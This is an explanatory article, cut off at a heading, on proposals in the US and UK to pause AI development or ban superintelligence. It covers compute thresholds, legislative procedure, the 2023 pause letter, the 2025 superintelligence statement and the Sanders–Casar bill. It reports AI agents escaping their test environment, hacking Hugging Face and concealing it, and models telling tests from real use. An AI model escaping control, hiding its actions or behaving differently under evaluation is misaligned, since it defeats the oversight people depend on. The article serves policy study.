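# Legislative proposals to pause AI development or prohibit superintelligence

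## What a legal halt to AI development consists of

A legal halt to AI development is a law that temporarily or indefinitely forbids some of the work of building more capable artificial intelligence. Campaigners have wanted one since March 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. A public statement in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. Members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament have since written bills that would impose such a halt. No government had enacted a ban on superintelligence by December 2026.

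### Frontier models, compute and superintelligence

The proposals concern general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Frontier models are the most capable of these at a given time. A model at the frontier one year has usually fallen behind it by the next, so a law against "frontier" training needs a fixed measure, or its scope will change every few months.

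Developers build such a model in two stages, which Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In pretraining, the model learns the patterns in a vast body of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months.

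Compute is a convenient legal threshold because a developer can calculate it before training begins, and large training runs need a large data centre that an inspector can find. But it is an imperfect measure of capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wrote that this seemed like bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since dangerous systems might soon need no more hardware than an unmonitored developer can obtain. A reply pointed out that the figure covers most of the models, not all, so the strongest may well have used more, but a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would still have missed some frontier models.

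Superintelligence is harder to define in law because no such system exists to measure. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) generally means AI that exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes a hypothetical AI with "a greater intellectual capacity than humans". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, in a 2014 book on the subject, is stricter and requires an intellect that *greatly* exceeds human performance in virtually every field. If a statute used the briefing's wording, a regulator could act once a system slightly surpassed humans, whereas Bostrom's would let a developer argue for a long time that its system did not yet qualify.

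Some drafters restrict a precursor to superintelligence, meaning a capability, resource or line of research that could lead to it. An obvious candidate for restriction is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI as already automating more of the work of building its successors.

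Supporters of a halt mainly fear that developers could lose control of AI systems whose goals conflict with human intentions. Rough recounts an incident from the summer of 2026 in which agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their test environment, hacked the machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal it. Supporters also point to social disruption and to misuse, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites an estimate that around 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies have some exposure to general-purpose AI. Opponents reply that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is, that superintelligence may be impossible, and that a halt would delay benefits in medicine and science while driving some research into secrecy. Governments have to act or wait before these disagreements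 are settled. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

### Pause, conditional pause, prohibition

A pause, or moratorium, is temporary. In the simplest version, the law sets a period, and work may resume when that period ends, whether or not the work has become safer.

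A conditional pause is a law that a legislature passes in advance and that stops development only if a stated event or finding occurs. AI companies have discussed a voluntary version. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits and commit not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a set milestone. As Kaplan explains, the limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text before the second stage of its training. Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, and Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. Companies could also drop their own commitments, which they could not do with a statute.

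A prohibition, or ban, has no set end date. It may still name a lifting condition, something that must be true before the halt ends, which makes it harder to distinguish from a pause. A "temporary" halt that continues until scientists agree on how to control superintelligence could last many decades, so a sponsor's choice of label is weak evidence of a halt's length.

### Four questions to ask of any proposal

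It is more useful to ask four things of the text:

- What does it forbid?
- What starts the halt?
- What ends it?
- Who enforces it?

A law can forbid training, release, research or the construction of data centres, and forbidding one does not forbid the others. The halt can begin on the date the law takes effect, or it can be triggered by a measurement or an official finding, in which case it depends on the reliability of the underlying test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A halt triggered by such tests might therefore never begin.

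The terms on which a halt ends determine who has to act. Its supporters carry the burden if it expires unless the legislature renews it, while developers carry the burden if it continues until an official certifies that conditions are safe. Enforcement requires an authority that can impose penalties, and that authority first needs information. Anthropic concedes that outsiders cannot currently see what goes on inside AI laboratories, and it has begun voluntarily publishing figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its compute. Countries that are party to an agreement face the same problem when they check that the others are keeping it, a process called verification.

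A hypothetical law could prohibit companies from using more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model if a national AI institute finds that a model has copied itself onto outside computers without permission. The ban would last until the institute certifies that developers can prevent this from happening again. The institute could inspect data centres, and courts could fine offenders.

This conditional pause forbids only large training runs, so companies could keep selling existing models and looking for ways to get more out of runs below the threshold. It takes effect only when the institute finds that an escape has occurred, so work would continue if a company concealed the escape or the institute hesitated. The pause has no end date, and if the institute never issued its certificate, the pause would become a prohibition without another vote. The institute's inspectors have no power abroad, where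 a competitor could train whatever its own government allows.

### How far a proposal can get

Anyone can publicly call for a halt, with or without legal wording. A published draft has legal wording but no standing in a legislature until a member introduces it, which means formally putting it before the chamber as a bill. A committee, a smaller group of members, may then examine and amend the bill. The whole chamber decides on it in a floor vote, and enactment makes it law. News coverage tends to blur the early stages, since a politician who "unveils" a ban may have issued a press release, a draft or an actual bill.

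### In the US Congress

Only a member of the House of Representatives or the Senate can introduce a bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a House member submits the text electronically or drops it into the hopper, a wooden box on the House floor, while a senator submits it to the clerks. The bill then receives a number, which begins with H.R. in the House and S. in the Senate. Looking for this number is the quickest way to check whether an announced bill formally exists, though having a number doesn't mean it has support. Simple and concurrent resolutions are also numbered but cannot become law. They let one or both chambers express a sentiment, such as concern about superintelligence, without binding anybody outside Congress.

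The Speaker then refers a House bill to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it, while a Senate bill nearly always goes to the one committee with jurisdiction over its main subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can consider, and the chair decides which ones to take up. At a hearing, witnesses argue over a bill's merits, but the hearing does not advance the bill. To advance it, the committee holds a markup, where members vote on amendments and then on whether to report the bill to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority to support the bill.

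A bill reported by committee is not guaranteed floor time. In the House, the majority party's leaders largely decide what comes up. They can use a fast procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes and requires two-thirds support, or have the Rules Committee write special terms that let the bill pass by simple majority. In the Senate, opponents can prolong debate to prevent a vote (a filibuster), and it usually takes 60 of the 100 senators to stop them.

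Both chambers must agree to identical text before the bill goes to the President, who has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto it. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto, but the Congressional Research Service notes that this is rare, and Congress typically has to accommodate the President's position much earlier. If a bill is unfinished when the two-year Congress ends, it lapses and its sponsors have to start again.

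A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, and the House does not vote on it. State legislatures can pass halts that apply within their own borders, unless a federal rule bars them from legislating on the subject (preemption).

### In the UK Parliament

In the UK Parliament, the government controls most of the timetable, and ministers introduce almost all legislation. A member of either House who is not a minister can introduce a private member's bill, but these rarely become law. According to the Institute for Government's *Private members' bills*, 110 of the 2,516 introduced between 2010 and 2024 became law, about one in 23.

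The 20 MPs drawn in a ballot at the start of each session have the best chance of passing a bill. Any other MP can present a bill without a speech or debate, or can try a ten-minute-rule motion, which asks the Commons for permission to introduce one. The MP gets ten minutes to make the case at a busy time of day, and one opponent may reply at similar length. The House votes only if somebody objects, as the Hansard Society's *What is a Ten Minute Rule Bill?* (2022) explains. Winning that vote lets the MP introduce the bill but does not mean the House approves of its contents. The bill may not have a text yet, and a sponsor who mainly wants publicity may never print one, in which case the bill cannot progress. The Institute for Government counted five ten-minute-rule bills that became law over 14 years.

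Second reading, the debate on a bill's principle, is the main obstacle for most private members' bills. The Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019) describes the procedure. The Commons reserves 13 Fridays a session for these bills and gives ballot bills priority on the first seven. Speeches have no time limit, so one or two opponents can keep talking until 2.30 pm, when debate stops. Supporters can force a decision only if 100 MPs vote to close the debate, and most MPs are away in their constituencies on Fridays. A bill that the House has not reached by 2.30 can pass second reading without debate, but a single objection, often from the government, blocks it.

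A bill that passes its second reading in the House of Commons goes to a committee, then to a report stage where MPs can amend it again, then to a third reading and on to the House of Lords before royal assent makes it law. A bill that requires public spending also needs a money resolution, which only ministers can propose, so they can stop the bill by declining to do so. A halt that relied on a new inspectorate would probably need a money resolution.

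A proposal blocked by procedure can still become law. In 2018 one MP's objection stopped a private member's bill against upskirting, the taking of photographs under someone's clothing, and the government then introduced its own legislation. Private members' bills have also made much larger changes, such as legalising abortion in Great Britain in 1967.

Campaigners can avoid the shortage of parliamentary time by proposing their measure as an amendment to a bill the government is already taking through Parliament. *Stages of a Bill through the House*, a guide by the serving peer Jenny Jones, describes how members of the Lords debate all their amendments in committee and withdraw them without a vote, then bring back the most important at report stage and vote on those with enough support. The government usually uses its Commons majority to remove the Lords' changes afterwards, so an amendment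 that peers passed may not appear in the final Act.

Peers can also raise a subject through a question for short debate, which lasts at most an hour and a half. Under the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders and Guide to the Proceedings*, the member who asks the question moves no motion and has no right of reply, and a minister answers at the end. The answer puts the government's position on record, but the House does not vote. A peer who wants a decision must table a resolution instead. If the House passes it, the resolution becomes the House's formal opinion but does not change the law.

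## The public demands: from the 2023 pause letter to the 2025 superintelligence statement

Campaigners first asked for a halt in open letters, three of which matter most. In March 2023 the signatories called for a six-month pause on training the largest models. In October 2025 a larger and more politically mixed group called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In July 2026 employees of the AI companies asked governments to develop the means of slowing down, without asking anyone to slow down yet. To turn any of the three into law, legislators would have had to write most of the provisions themselves.

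### The March 2023 letter

The earliest of these demands is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technologies, published the letter about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the company's most capable model. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign.

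The 2023 pause letter called on every AI laboratory to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It asked that the pause be "public and verifiable" and include all the key actors, and that governments "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly.

The request therefore went to companies first, with law as the fallback. But the letter gives no date for governments to step in, and it mentions no agency to enforce a moratorium and no penalty for breaking one. Fortune (2023) noted that it also does not explain how verification would work.

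The letter calls for a pause of "at least" six months, so six months is a minimum. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter does not specify whether training could resume after six months if no such protocols existed. It also sets a much stricter test, that nobody should develop powerful AI until there is confidence that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. A legislator could therefore use the letter to draft either a short moratorium based on the six-month term or something close to an indefinite ban based on the confidence test.

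A court would also have struggled to apply the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4". Power has no agreed unit, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so a competitor could not have calculated whether its next model would exceed that threshold. The phrase did keep the demand narrow. Companies could still sell and refine existing models and train smaller ones, and the institute thought only a very small group of developers could train anything larger.

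The letter ends with a list of longer-term policies, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public funding for safety research. The institute conceded in its FAQ that these would take longer than six months, but hoped a pause would build the political will for them.

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when the news broke, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and the count later reached 31,810. The early list was unreliable because somebody had shared the letter on social media before its release, and people added false names before the institute tightened its checks. Some genuine signatories qualified their support when reporters asked about it.

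### The six months that followed

No pause followed the letter. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to one (Mollman, 2023). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised the letter but added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. If that was true, OpenAI could have kept to the letter's terms for a while without changing its plans, and nobody outside the company could have checked. Investment kept growing, and Gizmodo (2023) concluded that the so-called pause had been "more like a firing gun". In September 2023 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

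Altman did sign the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, published in May 2023. Its single 22-word sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) remarked that this was hardly more nuanced than the letter Altman had criticized for lacking nuance. The statement was also much easier for the head of an AI company to sign, since it contains no request for a law or a pause.

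Governments did more than the companies, though none imposed a moratorium. The White House persuaded technology companies to make voluntary safety commitments, the US Congress held hearings, the European Union strengthened its draft AI law, and the UK called an international summit on frontier AI for November. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, was unimpressed, writing in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that "No new laws have passed." Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told Axios in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) that China's approval process for chatbots proves governments can slow releases if they want to.

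It is hard to know how much of the government activity the letter caused. GPT-4 would have alarmed people without it, and the EU had been working on its law since 2021. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed only that the letter had affected the conversation. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that an immediate pause had never seemed likely and that the main aim was to make people feel safe discussing a slowdown. The letter probably did achieve that, although campaigners who have just failed to get a pause have an obvious reason to describe their aim this way. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, thought the letter had damaged its own cause. He said its authors were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers whose cooperation they needed.

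By then the institute was instead asking governments to register large accumulations of computing resources, audit powerful systems, and license their deployment only if developers could prove them safe. Tegmark compared this to the US Food and Drug Administration, which keeps a drug off the market until the manufacturer has convinced its experts that the benefits outweigh the risks. Under such a scheme nobody has to decide in advance how long a pause should last, because each company has to wait until it can prove its system is safe.

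### The October 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, rests on the same idea. News coverage included Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). In a single sentence, the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which is "not lifted before" two conditions hold. There must be a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public must strongly support going ahead.

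That sentence does not define superintelligence, but a preamble describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, which its website now carries under a later date as Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, is looser, requiring only that the system outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. An AI that beat every human at two-thirds of such tasks and failed at the rest would count as superintelligence under the press release but not under the preamble. A legislator would have to choose between the two definitions, and the choice could make a ban apply years earlier or later.

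The 2025 statement is also difficult to turn into law because it would prohibit a result, superintelligence, rather than the activity of training, which was the subject of the 2023 letter. A company knows when it is training a model, but it may not know that the training run will produce superintelligence until the run has finished. A law that punished only the result would come too late for anyone who fears losing control of the system, so a drafter would probably also have to restrict precursors, none of which the statement mentions.

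Not all signatories understood the 2025 statement as a ban. Russell, who also signed the 2023 letter, said in the press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers think it could cause human extinction. This fits the comparison with drug licensing, which is not usually called a ban on untested medicines. But the statement does call for a "prohibition", and a developer, unlike a drug company, would have no regulator to apply to.

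The statement drew more than 15,000 signatures on its first day, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its website at one point displayed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The highest figure, on the institute's list of open letters in 2026, is 134,015, more than four times the total for the pause letter.

The 2025 statement also drew signatories from a much wider political range. They included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the retired US admiral Mike Mullen, two evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and five Nobel laureates also signed. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers, gave it scientific credibility. The Center for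 AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The institute has since extended the coalition to organisations. The American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, and campaign groups such as PauseAI have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of principles for keeping people in charge of AI.

This breadth is good evidence that worry about superintelligence does not follow party lines, but weaker evidence that the signatories would support the same bill. The preamble lists concerns from economic obsolescence to extinction, and people who fear mass unemployment may want a different law from people who fear a loss of control. Most of the political figures highlighted in the press release had also left office, so they could not introduce or vote on legislation.

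### Who could lift the prohibition

The statement does not specify who would certify a scientific consensus. A government could commission a survey of experts, and there is a precedent. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for AI companies to stop work when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That is a broad consensus by most standards, but the result may depend on which experts were chosen. Many of the researchers who know most about frontier models work for the companies that the ban would restrain. Including them in a survey would give those companies some influence over the result, but excluding them would lose much of the relevant knowledge.

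A standing panel could instead judge whether there is broad consensus, perhaps on the model of the one behind the *International AI Safety Report*. That panel reports where experts disagree but does not vote on whether a technology may proceed. A panel with that power would need a voting threshold. If "broad" meant nine in ten, slightly more than a tenth of the members could keep the ban in place indefinitely. A simple majority would allow development to resume over the objections of almost half of them.

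The panel would also have to specify what it had agreed on. The statement's condition that superintelligence *will* be developed safely is a prediction, and nobody can test a finished system while the law forbids building one. Scientists would have to judge from theory and from experiments on weaker models. In the press release, Bengio suggested aiming for designs that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". This standard is clearer than consensus, but nobody yet knows how to show that a design meets it.

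Public buy-in is easier to measure than scientific consensus but harder to define. An opinion poll would be cheap, and the institute published one alongside the statement, but poll results depend on how the questions are worded. A referendum would give a definite answer on a definite date, and a vote in an elected legislature might also count. The statement doesn't specify which public has to agree. If each country decided for itself, voters in one country could lift the ban there and expose everyone else to the result. If the whole world had to agree, no existing institution could hold the vote. The statement also has no provision for reinstating the ban if public opinion turned against superintelligence after the ban had ended.

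The phrase "not lifted before" makes the two conditions necessary but not sufficient, so a legislature could keep the ban even after scientists and the public were satisfied. If the ban were an ordinary statute in the US or the UK, a later law could also repeal it before either condition was met.

### Why the demand changed

In two and a half years, the institute went from calling for a short pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 to calling for an open-ended ban on superintelligence, which nobody had built. The letter and the statement suggest several reasons for the change.

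GPT-4 quickly became outdated as a threshold. By October 2025 OpenAI had released GPT-5, and a rule against training anything stronger than GPT-4 would have covered many ordinary commercial models. The superintelligence statement uses human ability as its threshold, which does not become outdated in the same way. Several companies had meanwhile declared that they meant to build superintelligence within a decade, and the preamble gives this as the reason for the statement. Campaigners could therefore now oppose a goal that the companies had announced themselves.

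The proposed six months was also too short. The institute had admitted that regulation would take longer, and once the period had passed, its supporters had nothing left to enforce and had to start a new campaign. Others had thought the demand too weak from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has argued for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote in *Time* in March 2023 that the letter should have asked for an indefinite halt, because making such systems safe might take decades. A prohibition that stays in force until set conditions are met avoids the problem of an expiring deadline.

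A ban on superintelligence was probably also easier to sign. A pause on the largest models would disrupt every leading company's next product and affect anyone waiting to use it, whereas a ban on superintelligence takes away no existing product. The 2025 press release presents the ban as an alternative to slowing AI down that leaves developers free to build controllable tools for health, energy and education. But unless the law defined precursors to superintelligence, a company could continue all its current work and deny that any of it was superintelligence development.

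### *Pacing the Frontier*

The employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, made a much more cautious demand. It appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and later said that the world "may have to pace the rate of AI development". The security breach had led OpenAI to stop training at least for a while, which the 2023 open letter had not done.

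The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the employees' text and many of their comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone can understand or control. They say every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools for a coordinated slowdown. They ask the US government to support international work on technical methods and governance arrangements that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over more of its own development.

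This request does not call for a halt, as The Decoder emphasised. It forbids nothing and has no trigger, and a government could meet it by funding verification research and opening talks with other countries. That makes it the easiest of the three to enact. It also addresses a gap in the 2023 demand, when campaigners asked for a verifiable pause but nobody had a way to verify one.

On the first day, 1,134 people signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic employees supplied 533 signatures, OpenAI's 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). A rough calculation using staff numbers from LinkedIn put the signatories at about 10 per cent of Anthropic's workforce, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Senior people were heavily represented, including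 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who later proposed legislation of his own, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

The cautious wording let people with different aims sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Vie McCoy opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, summarised the common ground as tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary".

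Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, welcomed the letter but objected to much of its language. He called "pace" a weasel word and thought the signatories should have asked for the option to *stop* before automated research accelerated out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred that version but thought the letter would have lost many signatures if it had used the word "stop". Both are probably right. The 2025 statement makes a clear demand, but few of its signatories could carry it out. Hundreds of people who build the technology signed the 2026 letter, which leaves open whether anyone should slow down.

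Others soon used similar language. In September 2026 the sponsors of three state AI safety laws, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), called on frontier laboratories to coordinate their pace until they had made progress on safety. They addressed companies, although as legislators they could have written a bill, and one signatory of the employees' letter had warned that competition law might hinder such coordination. When world leaders at the United Nations made similar calls later that month, Aguirre (2026) welcomed them in *Statement* but thought the situation urgent enough to need practical solutions. The Center for AI Safety, which had not asked for a law in 2023, was by then collecting signatures for Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a petition for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

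### Objections and replies

Altman complained that the 2023 letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI research group Google Brain, argued in March 2023 that only government intervention could realistically stop every team from training larger models, and that such intervention would be bad policy. On the threshold, the institute wrote in the FAQ that a pause could apply to training runs above a set amount of compute, which most researchers regarded as a good proxy for a model's power. On enforcement, Tegmark told Albergotti that very few companies make the necessary chips and that the sites using them draw megawatts of power and are visible from space.

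This was a good answer for 2023, but Tegmark undermined it in the same interview. He pointed out that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so AI of similar ability must be physically possible with far less hardware, and said developers were using so much only because their software was "incredibly lousy". If so, the threshold would become weaker every year as software improved. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that this has begun. A regulator could lower the limit in response, but would then have to inspect many more developers.

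The institute also cited the precedent of recombinant DNA. Biologists stopped some experiments with it in the 1970s, and the Asilomar conference of 1975 drew up rules under which most of the work could resume. But those biologists worked mainly in universities on public grants, so their funders could impose the rules, whereas AI companies have investors who expect them to beat their competitors.

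Another objection is that even if a pause held, developers could make a sudden leap when it ended. Chip factories would keep producing and researchers would keep finding better algorithms during the pause, so developers would have a stock of unused improvements, often called an overhang. Nora Belrose, a machine learning researcher, made this argument in a September 2023 essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. If the largest training run a company can afford doubles in size every six months, then after a one-year ban on large runs the company could go straight to a run four times the size of its last one. If algorithms had also become twice as efficient, the effect would be that of an eightfold increase. Researchers would have no chance to study the models in between, which might have revealed problems while they were still small.

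Supporters of a pause can reply that the eightfold model still arrives no earlier than it would have without one, so the pause removes gradual warning but does not shorten the time available. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what safety researchers can do in a year with only the existing models. Belrose thought they needed new models to learn from. One commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes had once considered a pause pointless, because a year's delay in the days of GPT-2 would have changed nothing. He now thought six months might be decisive because AI agents had made the best safety researchers so much faster. A law could limit the stock itself by restricting chips or data centres as well as training. An open-ended ban would set no date for developers to restart together, but if it collapsed after ten years, the jump would be far larger than after six months.

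Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for research on bias in AI, and others argued that the 2023 letter promoted a science-fiction scenario and distracted from harms that AI was already causing. The letter's first reference is a paper that Gebru co-wrote. The institute replied that the two concerns are compatible and that it had supported measures against discrimination, misleading claims and autonomous weapons. Tegmark said that infighting between the two camps was "just helping Big Tech divide and conquer", in an interview preserved in AIPressRoom's *Six months on from the "pause" letter*.

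These replies defend the campaigners' motives better than they defend the pause. A halt on models stronger than GPT-4 would have done nothing about discrimination or misinformation from GPT-4 and its predecessors. The letter's proposals on liability, auditing and watermarking could have helped, but the letter did not become known for them. Critics also accused the signatories of exaggerating what AI could do. The institute accepted that it might be wrong about how soon human-level AI would arrive, but argued that the consequences were serious enough to prepare for anyway. AI systems have since advanced enough that this criticism is much weaker.

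Ng also argued that a moratorium would delay useful applications in education, healthcare and food. The loss would have been modest for a six-month pause that left existing models on sale. It could be much larger for an indefinite ban, but the 2025 signatories answered that AI's benefits don't require superintelligence. In the press release, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called for AI tools that help to cure diseases and solve practical problems, and Harari said that controllable tools would deliver AI's benefits more reliably and safely. Many diseases may be curable without superintelligence, but that is a judgement about research nobody has done yet. Their answer also depends on regulators being able to distinguish a powerful tool from an early superintelligence, which is difficult when companies use the same general-purpose model for medicine, programming and AI research.

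Because the 2025 demand covered a longer period, campaigners also lost one of their better replies to worries about foreign competition, chiefly from China. In 2023 the institute could point out that six months was too short for anyone to catch up.

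## A ban defined by human-level ability: the US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The 2025 statement left legislators to define superintelligence, decide which earlier work to restrict and find somebody to enforce the ban. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a way to do all three. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause work on the largest AI models until a new federal department had written safety rules.

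The sponsors describe the Sanders–Casar ban as permanent and name no condition for lifting it, so only a later Act of Congress could end it. That makes the ban stricter than the 2025 statement, which would let a prohibition end once there was scientific consensus and public buy-in.

### From announcement to text

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026, before they had released its text. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office, called it "forthcoming legislation" and included a short summary. The sponsors released the text on 23 September. That day, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the proposal as "as-yet unnumbered", so it was still a draft with no formal standing in either chamber. Some outlets misstated the bill's status. MeriTalk, for example,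 reported that Sanders had "introduced" it on 3 September, when only the summary was public.

There is no sign in news coverage from October and November that the bill has since received a number, gone to a committee or gained further cosponsors. This is weaker evidence than an official record because reporters often ignore routine referrals, though they would probably have noticed a hearing or a vote. Sanders's separate bill to halt data centre construction, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), did receive a number, S. 4214, and went to the Commerce Committee on 25 March. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Sanders and Casar will almost certainly have to reintroduce the superintelligence ban.

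The sponsors presented their bill as a response to that summer's incidents. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that AI systems had escaped their control and hacked into other companies' systems. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach that led to the attack on Hugging Face. According to the press release, all three companies had also promised to stop or pause if their technology outgrew their safeguards, but none had taken meaningful steps to honour this. That criticism is a little unfair to OpenAI, which, by Altman's account, paused training after the incident. But OpenAI could decide when to resume, and the bill would take that decision away from it.

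These incidents support the bill's requirement for closer supervision of existing systems more than they support a ban on superintelligence. The agents involved were not superintelligent by any common definition, so such a ban alone would not have stopped them.

### Two ways to qualify as superintelligence

The bill's definition has two parts, and a system that meets either one is illegal. According to Sanders and Casar's September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the first part covers a system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that "can easily be modified" to reach that level.

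The summary's threshold is much lower than the usual one. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes superintelligence as a system that exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains. Under the summary's wording, a system need only match humans, not necessarily the best ones, across a broad range of tasks. Many people would call such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can reason about as well as a person. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI's president had said on the day of the announcement that the company's new model might qualify as AGI. If so, the ban would have covered a product that had already been released.

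The sponsors seem to have raised the threshold before they published the text. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the text covers a system that *beats* human cognitive performance in *most* domains or tasks. Roll Call and an Associated Press story in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), both use "exceeds". Since three separate accounts agree, the drafters probably dropped "match", although all three are paraphrases. None mentions easily modifiable systems, so it is less clear whether the drafters kept that phrase.

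In the summary, the second part of the definition covers AI with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The accounts of the later text add humanity's destruction. A system that was good enough at hacking, persuasion or designing pathogens could meet this part of the definition without being better than people at most things. It would not need to intend any harm.

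A regulator could not test this part of the definition directly, because only the catastrophe itself would show conclusively that a system met it. Evaluators would have to test the system for component skills, such as breaking into a network or copying itself to another computer, and then judge whether those skills together would enable it to disempower humanity. Two competent teams could easily disagree on that judgment. "Undermining" a government is a much weaker condition than overthrowing one. Propaganda can undermine a government, and ordinary chatbots can write propaganda, so a court would have to read the example narrowly to exclude them.

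### Whether the ban covers models already on sale

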